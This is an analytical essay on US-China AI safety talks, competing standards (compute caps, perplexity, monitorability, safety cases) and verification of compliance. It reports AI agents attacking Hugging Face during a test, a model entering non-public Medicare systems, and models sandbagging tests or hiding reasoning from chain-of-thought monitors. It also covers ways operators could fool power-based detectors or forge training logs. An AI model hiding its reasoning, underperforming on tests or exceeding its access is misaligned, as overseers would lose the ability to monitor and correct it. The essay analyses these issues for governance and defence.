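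In Shenzhen, Xi called on the United States and China to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He had proposed a global AI body at the previous year's APEC summit in South Korea.

China also objects to American-led groups. When reporters asked about a new AI supply chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said that AI is the common wealth of humanity. She said governments should not divide the field by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles (Zeng (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The same objection would apply to Amodei's second step, in which democracies agree on standards before approaching China.

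These statements support talks and shared institutions, but none includes an offer to stop Chinese developers from building superintelligence. A country that is behind in AI also has reasons to favour global governance that have little to do with safety. A UN body would give China more influence over the leading American companies, and calling for one requires little of China while the United States refuses. China's support would be easier to judge if an American president accepted the idea and asked which Chinese projects would stop.

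Abiri, writing in Caixin for Chinese readers, thinks the dialogue should turn next to what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He argues that the incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and that an idea that is now official US policy stands in the way of going further. His proposal would bring the talks much closer to a common safety standard, but it comes from an outside scholar, not the Chinese government.

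### Chips and export controls

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne reports that the new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Five days later the United States added several Southeast Asian companies to its export blacklist, including one linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to a headline in Caixin.

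Export controls make an agreement harder. China sees them as a sign that the United States intends to win, which makes Beijing less likely to believe that Washington would wait. They also make the terms of a slowdown unequal. If both countries froze their largest training runs while the controls remained, China would be agreeing to stay behind in chips as well as in models. The Chinese government, which asks for a relationship between equals, would find that hard to defend.

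But the chip controls haven't stopped the talks. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they were not on the agenda in September, and Huxiu argues that both sides deliberately kept them separate from the incident channel. On 8 September, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, meaning training their own models on the outputs of American ones. China rejected the accusation and still attended the talks. However, those talks were about accidents, and a slowdown would be much harder to separate from chips.

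Bessent's remarks suggest that an American offer to relax chip export controls in exchange for verifiable limits may be worth less to China than it once was. He said the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which is not Nvidia's best, and that Chinese buyers have ordered few because China is building its own chip industry. He also thinks that industry is probably many years behind. If he is right about both, China might not concede much for more H200s but could still want Nvidia's best chips, which the United States is least willing to sell.

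In October China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters, but said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Such controls could also complicate a safety agreement, since testers in the two countries would need to exchange technical details about their models. China has also restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, and the presidents did not settle that dispute in Shenzhen.

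The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than the gap between the two countries' chips. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in early October, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Models with similar benchmark scores can still differ greatly in their ability to do AI research. Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months.

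When the United States and China are close in AI capability, neither can count on winning, so racing looks like a worse gamble. But a country that waits alone also loses its position sooner, so it has more need to be sure that the other will wait too. If anything, a close race makes an agreement more valuable and a unilateral pause less likely.

### Human control of military decisions

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI goes further than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much further, because Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The first wording would rule out a drone choosing a target by itself, while the second might allow it if the strike were small. EconoTimes reports only Xi's general call for AI to stay under human control.

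Bessent stressed that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect this understanding. The presidents could agree on it partly because neither wants a machine to start a war, and partly because a promise to keep people involved does not prevent either country from building more capable systems. The understanding is evidence that they can agree on AI when the restriction requires them to give up little.

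The armed forces would see a slowdown in AI training as a limit on their future strength, because both governments expect advanced AI to help with intelligence, cyber operations and weapons. Amodei fears that China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies, and officials in Beijing, who can read his statements, have a similar fear about the United States. An agreement might exempt narrow military systems, but the same chips can train both a targeting system and a general-purpose model, so inspectors would have to enter facilities that armed forces keep secret.

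Aguirre's institute reports that ministers and UN officials at a New York forum in September called for negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons to begin in November. Such a treaty would govern how armies use AI but would barely affect the development of superintelligence.

### Politics at home

Trump is the most obvious political obstacle. He has praised his relationship with Xi and agreed to guardrails in principle, but he opposes strong regulation. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A later president might sign an agreement, especially if voters demanded it.

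American law makes agreement harder. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so a party with 34 senators can block one. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can drop it. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether an American promise would outlast the administration that made it, and that doubt makes agreement less likely even if they trust the current president. Congress cannot negotiate with China in the president's place, which limits what the midterm elections in November can change, although the Future of Life Institute declared after them that "the pro-human movement is winning".

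Chip policy is especially sensitive. Spying allegations involving Nvidia became a scandal shortly before the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent had voiced differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he later played them down. An American official who proposed selling China better chips in exchange for safety limits would risk accusations of disloyalty, even if the limits were good.

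Outsiders can see much less of the debate in China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, said that official talks matter because they show that China's leadership approves. Once the leadership has approved a subject, Chinese officials and researchers can discuss it with Americans. But the leadership could also end the discussions quickly, with little warning to foreigners.

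### Governments without frontier developers

Twenty-two countries adopted the September declaration, but most governments cannot stop a training run in California or Hangzhou. The strongest direct pressure they can apply is to restrict access to their markets. Aguirre wants every country to license AI developers and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. Countries with large markets could together cost a developer a good deal of money by excluding it, even if neither the United States nor China agreed.

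Denying a company market access, like any condition on release, does not stop it from using its best models internally. A company that expects superintelligence to be worth far more than its foreign sales could accept exclusion. Exclusion also hurts the country that imposes it, because its businesses lose tools that their competitors abroad are using. Suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines can also restrict internal development by withholding their products, but the United States is trying to bind its partners more closely to its own policy, as its supply-chain agreement with nine countries shows.

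Smaller states also bear some of the risk. During an internal OpenAI training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, a model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed individual patients' records. An incident channel between China and the United States would not have required anyone to warn Australia. Smaller states could ask to join such a channel, or demand their own right to prompt notice as a condition of access to their markets. That right would be easier to win than a veto over deployment.

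### What incidents have changed

Governments have sometimes imposed new restraints after nuclear or aviation accidents. If they reacted to AI accidents the same way, 2026 should have brought new restraints on AI. In the best-known incident that year, AI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running. The UN panel issued its warning after the attack, and Hugging Face's chief executive later briefed the Security Council. The White House accord also includes a clause against unintended hacking, which Mascellino links to a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

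The incidents changed what leaders talked about and what some companies promised, but the accord is voluntary, and Trump rejected international governance in the same week as the panel's warning. No government has announced that it will hold back a more capable model because of what happened to Hugging Face.

A military mistake may have had more influence. According to a CNN report of 18 September, retold by Huxiu, an American intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot during the conflict with Iran, and it wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst found the intelligence was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter.

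Two days after the report, American and Chinese negotiators met in New York for eight hours, and within a week they announced the incident channel. Huxiu thinks the mistake helped bring about the channel. The timing fits this explanation, but neither government has linked the mistake to the channel, and negotiators had probably prepared the talks well before CNN published its story. Both governments may have known about the mistake since the spring, which would make Huxiu's explanation more plausible. If Huxiu is right, the incident led the governments to agree on how to warn each other, but not on any measure that would have prevented the mistake.

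Incidents can also strengthen the case for racing. Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. People who see an incident as proof that developers cannot control their systems will give racing alone a lower score, while those who see it as proof of what an enemy could do will give it a higher one. Huxiu cites a British research centre that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI slipping out of control by August, 306 of them in July, but more cases will not bring the governments closer together if each treats them as a reason to stay ahead.

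### What they might sign next

The next agreements are likely to be modest. At a Brookings discussion in October, Chan suggested that the United States and China start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and build from there. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, thought the best near-term result might be something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. He proposed technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, building secure test environments, and evaluating models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Both men hoped for a regular dialogue and a working incident channel, which Chan considered feasible.

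James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable model at this stage. He said the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. His view counts against an early treaty to halt development, but not against the technical work on which a later treaty would depend.

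Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could define "minimum guardrails", set a date for the dialogue or decide who will answer the incident line, but none of these would require either country to change its plans. An agreement to delay deployment would require the American government to give up its claim that leading is the best protection, and the Chinese government to accept limits it has not yet offered. Neither looks likely during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. In the AI Futures Project's scenario for a managed slowdown, the two countries make their deal later in 2029 at the earliest, and Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet well before then.

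## Whether a common safety standard can be written

If American and Chinese negotiators agreed to delay deploying superintelligence, they would still need a written standard that both countries could apply in the same way. It would have to name a quantity to measure, set a threshold, and specify what evidence a developer must produce before exceeding it. A building code might measure height, set the threshold at thirty metres, and require a second staircase in anything taller. For AI, researchers can offer several quantities to measure, all with known faults, but nobody has a reliable way to choose the threshold or judge the evidence.

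### Training compute

Compute is the easiest quantity to define. An operation is the same thing in California and Hangzhou, and engineers can work out the total from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. But compute measures what goes into a model, and better algorithms keep getting more out of it. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, double the rate that Scher and colleagues use. If a capability needs C₀ operations today, after t years it needs

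C(t) = C₀ ÷ 6ᵗ.

A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. The requirement would fall below the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose in a little over two and a half years, or in just over four years at their slower rate.

A fixed limit therefore loosens without anyone deciding to loosen it. If both powers had to approve every revision, a government that wanted a laxer limit could get one by refusing to revise it. Negotiators could instead write the reduction into the text, dividing the limit by six each year. After three years, a limit of 10²⁴ would fall to 4.6 × 10²¹, which sixteen H100 chips can reach in a little over three days. Inspectors would then have to look for very small clusters, and if the estimate of sixfold gains was too high, the limit would forbid harmless work.

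The chief scientists of the two leading American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, describe the role of compute differently. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates have usually been too high. A limit of 10²⁶ would not have covered those models. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki gives compute the primary role in *An Alien Mind* (2026), describing new algorithms largely as discoveries that researchers make while working toward larger computers.

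Both can be right if researchers need a lot of compute to find better algorithms, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In that case, a limit on the size of one training run would miss much of the progress, while a limit on all the compute a company spends on research would also slow the search for better algorithms.

### Benchmark scores

Testing a finished model measures its abilities directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. They have risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models.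 At that rate they grow roughly tenfold a year, so the leading models could pass a threshold that looked distant when talks began before anyone signed an agreement.

Kinniment and colleagues find that abilities are getting harder to measure. To tell whether a model can do a month's work, testers need month-long tasks and skilled people to attempt them for comparison. No human could serve as the comparison for a superintelligence. Pachocki says that current training methods improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones, which makes it difficult to say exactly how capable a model is.

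A legal limit would also give developers near it a reason to want low test scores, whereas companies now want high ones. A developer could easily lower a model's score by leaving out the tools or instructions that bring out its best work. A model that recognised the test might also hold back by itself.

### The share of research that AI does

If the main fear is recursive self-improvement, a standard could include measurements of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor them.

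The first measure is the most relevant to a limit but also the hardest to define. An AI might write 95% of a company's code while people choose every experiment. The result also becomes extremely sensitive near the top. In a simple model where AI does its share of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research can go at most

1 ÷ (1 − s)

times as fast, where s is the automated share. At 90% the maximum is tenfold, and at 99% it is a hundredfold. Two auditors who disagreed by nine percentage points, which would be easy if one counted hours and the other counted tasks, would disagree tenfold about the possible speed.

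### Perplexity

OpenAI's preferred metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose the text is three words long and the model, predicting one word at a time, gave the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is its inverse, 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

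Researchers usually report the logarithm, which they call log-perplexity or loss. In the example, it falls from ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Lower scores are better because a model that can follow a proof or a computer program predicts the next line better.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on an enormous body of text. Pachocki therefore wants developers to compare their progress on that process and use the comparison to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has an advantage over a compute limit because it reflects improvements in algorithms. It also doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions, which models could eventually answer in full.

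OpenAI's own scores show why the choice of measure matters. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the 13 models that OpenAI has scored since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If negotiators set a threshold 0.05 below the best model's score, developers would need more than two years to reach it at the old pace but less than four months at the new one.

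But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. It describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and gets rewards for success. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's article, gives four OpenAI models' scores on pretraining loss and on AECI, an index of overall capability.

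| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but is less capable than o1 or o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. Three Claude models with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit based on perplexity alone would hardly have distinguished models that reason through problems from earlier ones.

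According to oaoage, Kaplan sees two further problems with a cap on loss. Developers can shift the measured loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. The cap would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models more capable. He would combine several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

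The scores don't yet allow comparisons between companies either. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so they can compare only the slopes of their curves. Mowshowitz points out that models also divide text differently into tokens, the words or pieces of words they predict. Scoring per character would remove that difference, but the United States and China would still need a shared test text that neither country's developers had trained on. They would also have to negotiate which language to use and who would keep the text secret.

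### Drawing the line

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

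Altman and Brockman want limits even for a superintelligence that shares human values, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Their position goes further than OpenAI's earlier condition that developers must be able to align and control such systems.

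The proposal leaves out most of what a treaty would need. It gives no number for the first limit, no timetable and no penalty, and it does not say who would check compliance. Faisal notes that it does not mention a role for governments. Pachocki had been more specific about enforcement in September, when he called in *An Alien Mind* for "widely mandated safety bars" that independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

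The missing number is hard to supply because nobody knows which dangerous abilities appear at which score. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's chart. Engineers who set a bridge's load limit know roughly how much weight would break it, but AI negotiators would have to choose a safety margin without knowing where the danger begins. A more cautious margin would also forbid more useful work.

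Any capability limit would also favour one country. A limit just above the best American models would stop American companies first while Chinese ones caught up. If it were set just above the best Chinese models, American companies would have to shelve systems they already had. A common standard could be scientifically reasonable and still fail because an American developer would reach the limit first.

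### Safety cases

Aviation and nuclear engineers use safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, to decide whether a system is safe enough to operate. A safety case begins with a main claim, for instance that a model will not cause a catastrophe while a company uses it for research. Engineers break this claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, and support each with tests, records or analysis. Reviewers then look for any claim that the evidence does not support.

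A developer could argue that its model is too weak to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop the model if it tried, or that the model would not try. The argument from weakness can't work for a superintelligence. No one can yet show that a model would never try, since that would require reliable alignment. The case that a very capable system is safe therefore depends mostly on its safeguards.

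OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

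If nobody can currently write a convincing safety case, a standard that requires one would act as a halt until somebody can. The choice between a halt and a standard, which divides many of the proposals, would then matter less. The main difference is that under a standard, a developer could end the halt by producing evidence, without a new political decision.

Even with a common standard, a treaty would have to specify who decides whether a model meets it. Suppose American and Chinese reviewers read the same safety case and disagree. If both must approve, either government has a veto and can use it to hold back a rival's model. If one approval is enough, the more lenient reviewer sets the standard for both. A panel of neutral experts might avoid the deadlock, but most people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them work for the companies or for one of the two governments.

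### Monitorability as the first test

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This is a much narrower test than whether a model is safe. To measure it, testers can instruct a model to attempt something forbidden, run it many times, and count how often a monitor catches it.

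Much current monitoring relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers or acts. A second AI usually reads this text for signs of a harmful plan. Pachocki explains that if developers reward only the results and never judge the reasoning, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. OpenAI has tried to train its models this way since it developed its first reasoning models.

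But he reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. The models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and with better pretraining, they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

AISI's tests support him. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot check steps the model doesn't write down.

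Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when testers ask them to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test shows that models can do this, but AISI has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

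These results help to explain why OpenAI pairs perplexity with monitorability. If better pretraining lets models reason without writing their reasoning down, then falling perplexity is a sign that monitors may soon see less of it. The results also mean that a strict monitorability test might stop the leading developers almost at once, perhaps because of models they already use, so a developer that proposes the test must be willing to fail it.

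A badly written test could lead models to hide their plans. If passing depended on reasoning that looked clear and innocent, developers would be tempted to reward models for producing it. The standard would have to forbid that kind of training, or test whether monitors catch harmful actions even when the reasoning looks innocent. Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that read a network's internal activity. AISI cautions that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work, so a treaty should not permanently require any one of them.

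### Capping research compute instead

The AI Futures Project thinks the pace of AI development should not depend on safety cases yet. Lifland argues that, given the current state of risk assessment, officials who decide whether to block a model have to make contested judgement calls. He still wants governments to have that power, because he trusts companies' judgement of their own risks even less. To set the overall pace, he prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Two governments could apply such a cap even if they disagreed completely about how dangerous the latest model was.

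A cap on research compute would also act earlier than a threshold, and could slow the efficiency gains that undermine limits on training runs. If it cut those gains from sixfold to threefold a year, a capability that now needs 10²⁶ operations would fit under a ceiling of 10²⁴ after about four years instead of two and a half.

Regulators would still have to decide what counts as research that improves capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that still slows progress when companies relabel their work to escape it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield would exempt some safety research and product work, so that companies can use spare compute for safety and the public keeps access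 to models. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, and would drop the exemptions for narrow safety and product work if those proved too hard to judge.

Those doubtful cases may include some of the most useful safety research. Pachocki says progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to progress in AI itself. For example, training on human feedback made models follow people's wishes better and was essential to the first useful AI assistants. A strict cap would slow such research, while a generous exemption would let companies keep improving their models by calling the work safety research.

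Amodei prefers capability thresholds, which let a company that develops better safeguards move sooner, whereas a cap slows careful and careless companies alike. A cap also doesn't establish when a system is safe enough to deploy. Lifland's group wants to hold back dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, so it too will eventually need a way to tell when they do. A cap is most defensible as a way to gain time while researchers work out what a good safety case would look like.

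The form of the cap also matters between countries. If each company could spend a fifth of its compute on research, American companies would keep their advantage in chips. An equal absolute limit would constrain China much less than the United States, at least until China's chip industry caught up. Although operations can be counted objectively, deciding how many each country may use is as political as any judgement about risk.

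### What existing texts already share

Negotiators could start from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, though Meta declined to sign it. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code agree to assess severe risks, including loss of control, to test their models, to report serious incidents, and to state in advance what level of risk they would accept. But each developer chooses that level, so two companies can both comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

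The EU's AI Act, which the code supports, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold dates from the law's adoption in 2024. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, reaching the same capability two years later would take only about 2.8 × 10²³ operations. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but rivals would find it much harder to build that flexibility into an agreement.

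International standards bodies have concentrated on how organisations manage risk. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibility for AI, assess its effects and keep improving its procedures. Auditors in many countries can certify compliance, and American and Chinese experts both sit on the committee responsible for it. But a company could meet the standard and still build a model that nobody can control, because the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

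The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, gives governments a shared account of the evidence. Countries including the United States and China nominated experts to advise on the first edition, published in January 2025. The report recommends no policies. This made it easier for rival governments to take part, but it also means the report cannot settle where a common standard should set its safety threshold.

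These texts recommend much the same process. Developers should look for severe risks, test for them, record their findings and report what goes wrong. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) aims to extend this process to companies' internal work, since risks now emerge during development. AISI does not want to impose requirements, but hopes the practices it develops with companies will later inform formal standards. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also calls for common measurements and incident reports.

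The two powers could probably sign a text of that kind soon, with agreed definitions, a shared set of tests and a duty to report incidents. To make it a condition for deployment, they would have to add a rule for models whose safety nobody can yet judge. They could forbid such models until the evidence improves, or allow them until somebody proves them dangerous. Testing cannot settle that choice, and if the text leaves it out, each government could choose for itself.

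## Whether compliance can be checked and enforced

An agreement between rivals depends on verification, since each party must be able to check that the others comply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks: that developers described their declared work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so its risk of getting caught is roughly the risk that this check catches it.

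The table sets out five claims that inspectors might check, from easiest to hardest.

| Claim | Main method | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre exists | Satellite images, permits, power records | Its location | Works now for large sites |
| It holds a stated number of chips | Inspection, and tracing chips from the factory | Its layout and owners | Inspection works now; full tracing needs setting up |
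| The chips do only permitted work | Power sensors, traffic records, features inside chips | Details of models and users' data | Early experiments |
| A declared training run is the real one | Repeating random parts of it | Weights, data and code | Needs development |
| The model passed a safety test | Running the test on hardware both sides trust | Weights and test questions | Small pilots |

### Buildings and chips

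A government can easily find a large data centre without the owner's consent. Satellite images show its cooling equipment, and permits and company documents often give its power supply, from which analysts can estimate how many chips it holds. Publishing locations might help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

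Inspectors have to go inside a data centre to count its chips exactly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Inspectors could compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as they do at nuclear sites, and leave tamper-evident cameras to show whether anyone removes chips between visits.

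Inspectors also need to know how many chips should exist. Manufacturers could record each chip they sell, and inspectors could trace random samples from the factory to the data centre and eventually to destruction. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this is feasible because few companies are involved. For example, only three make the specialised memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Chips sold before an agreement are harder to trace because inspectors would have to work out who owns them.

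Many developers rent their chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing cloud companies' billing and allocation records to work out how much computation each customer has bought:

operations = peak speed × share of peak used × seconds × number of chips.

A customer that ran 1,000 H100s at half their peak speed for 30 days would use about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Customers could split their work among several cloud companies, so the companies would need to share records.

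### What the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, but they draw electricity in different patterns for each task. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia chip to record its current for 23.4 hours. The detector was fitted only to permitted work, either answering queries or sitting idle, so that it would flag anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the queries, with a median delay of three seconds. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of training, and one's detection rate fell to 43% when training was disguised in a way it had not seen.

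The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should produce. But Kimpson tested only one chip, a small model, and an operator who did not adapt to the detector.

A dishonest operator could also spoil the detector during setup by slipping training into the recordings used to set its alarm threshold. The threshold came from 340 five-second recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 recordings of training, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely but raised no extra alarms on permitted work. Testing it on undisguised training did not reveal the fault. Inspectors would therefore need to control the chips closely while making the first recordings.

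*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that an outside power meter could detect training in which many chips work in sync, even when the operator hid it among the queries it had declared. Varying the amount of real work in each training step weakened the detector.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford study, that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a model. Kimpson's equipment took nearly 200,000 readings a second. Inspectors might have to keep such readings inside a sealed device that reports only alarms. Average readings for a whole building are much safer to share but show less.

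Another method is to record what enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that stores a hash of all this traffic and the time it passed. The hashes do not reveal the content. If inspectors later ask about a period, the operator must produce declared work that matches the hashes from that period. Harack and colleagues warn that an operator could still hide information in what looks like noise, such as the last digits of numbers.

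Features built into the chips could give the most precise record of what the chips compute, but attackers have often broken such features. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion. Engineers could instead fit separate devices to existing chips, and Harack and colleagues think designing and installing them might take as little as several months of focused work. In 2025 they judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on data centre computation, but could have a complete system for doing so after five years of serious effort.

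### Whether the declared run is the real one

A developer could use its chips to train a forbidden model but declare that it trained a small, permitted one. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that inspectors check such declarations by repeating parts of the training, and most later schemes build on his proposal.

The developer divides the training run into segments and saves the model's weights at the start and end of each. It gives inspectors hashes of the saved weights, the data and the code before it knows which segments they will check. The inspectors then choose segments at random, rerun each one from its starting weights, and compare the result with the weights saved at the end. They have to allow small differences, because chips do not always round numbers in the same way.

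If 5% of the segments are false, a randomly chosen one is genuine 95% of the time. The chance that 60 random checks find at least one false segment is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

If a log is divided into 10,000 equal segments, repeating 60 of them takes only 0.6% of the original computation. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that would take 1,000 H100s about a week. Smaller falsifications are harder to find. If 1% of the segments are false, 60 checks have only a 45% chance of finding at least one, and inspectors need about 300 checks to raise that chance to 95%.

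The calculation assumes that the developer cannot predict the choice or alter the log afterwards, and that repeating a false segment always exposes it. If repeating exposed only four in five false segments, the chance of detection would fall to 91%. A clever developer might evade detection much more often. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer may be able to fabricate results that pass a repeat without having done the original training, and researchers do not yet have complete tests for such forgeries. The log must also cover everything the chips did, so inspectors would need sensors as well.

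The calculation's most important assumption is that no site is hidden. A developer that keeps an accurate log in one data centre and trains its forbidden model in a hidden one will pass all 60 checks, and raising the number to 6,000 would not change that.

Repeating a segment requires the weights, data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments would build, inspect and guard. It would take in each side's files and release only the result of the check. They note that experts do not believe any civilian AI data centre can withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces, so the neutral centre would need better protection than those companies run today.

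### Whether the model passed its safety test

The neutral data centre could also run safety tests. The developer would not see the inspectors' questions, so it could not train its model on the answers, and the inspectors would not see the model's weights. AISI has tried this kind of confidential testing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

After testing a model, inspectors would have to confirm that it is the one the developer uses. They could compare hashes of the weights, or check that the tested model reproduces a random sample of the deployed model's answers.

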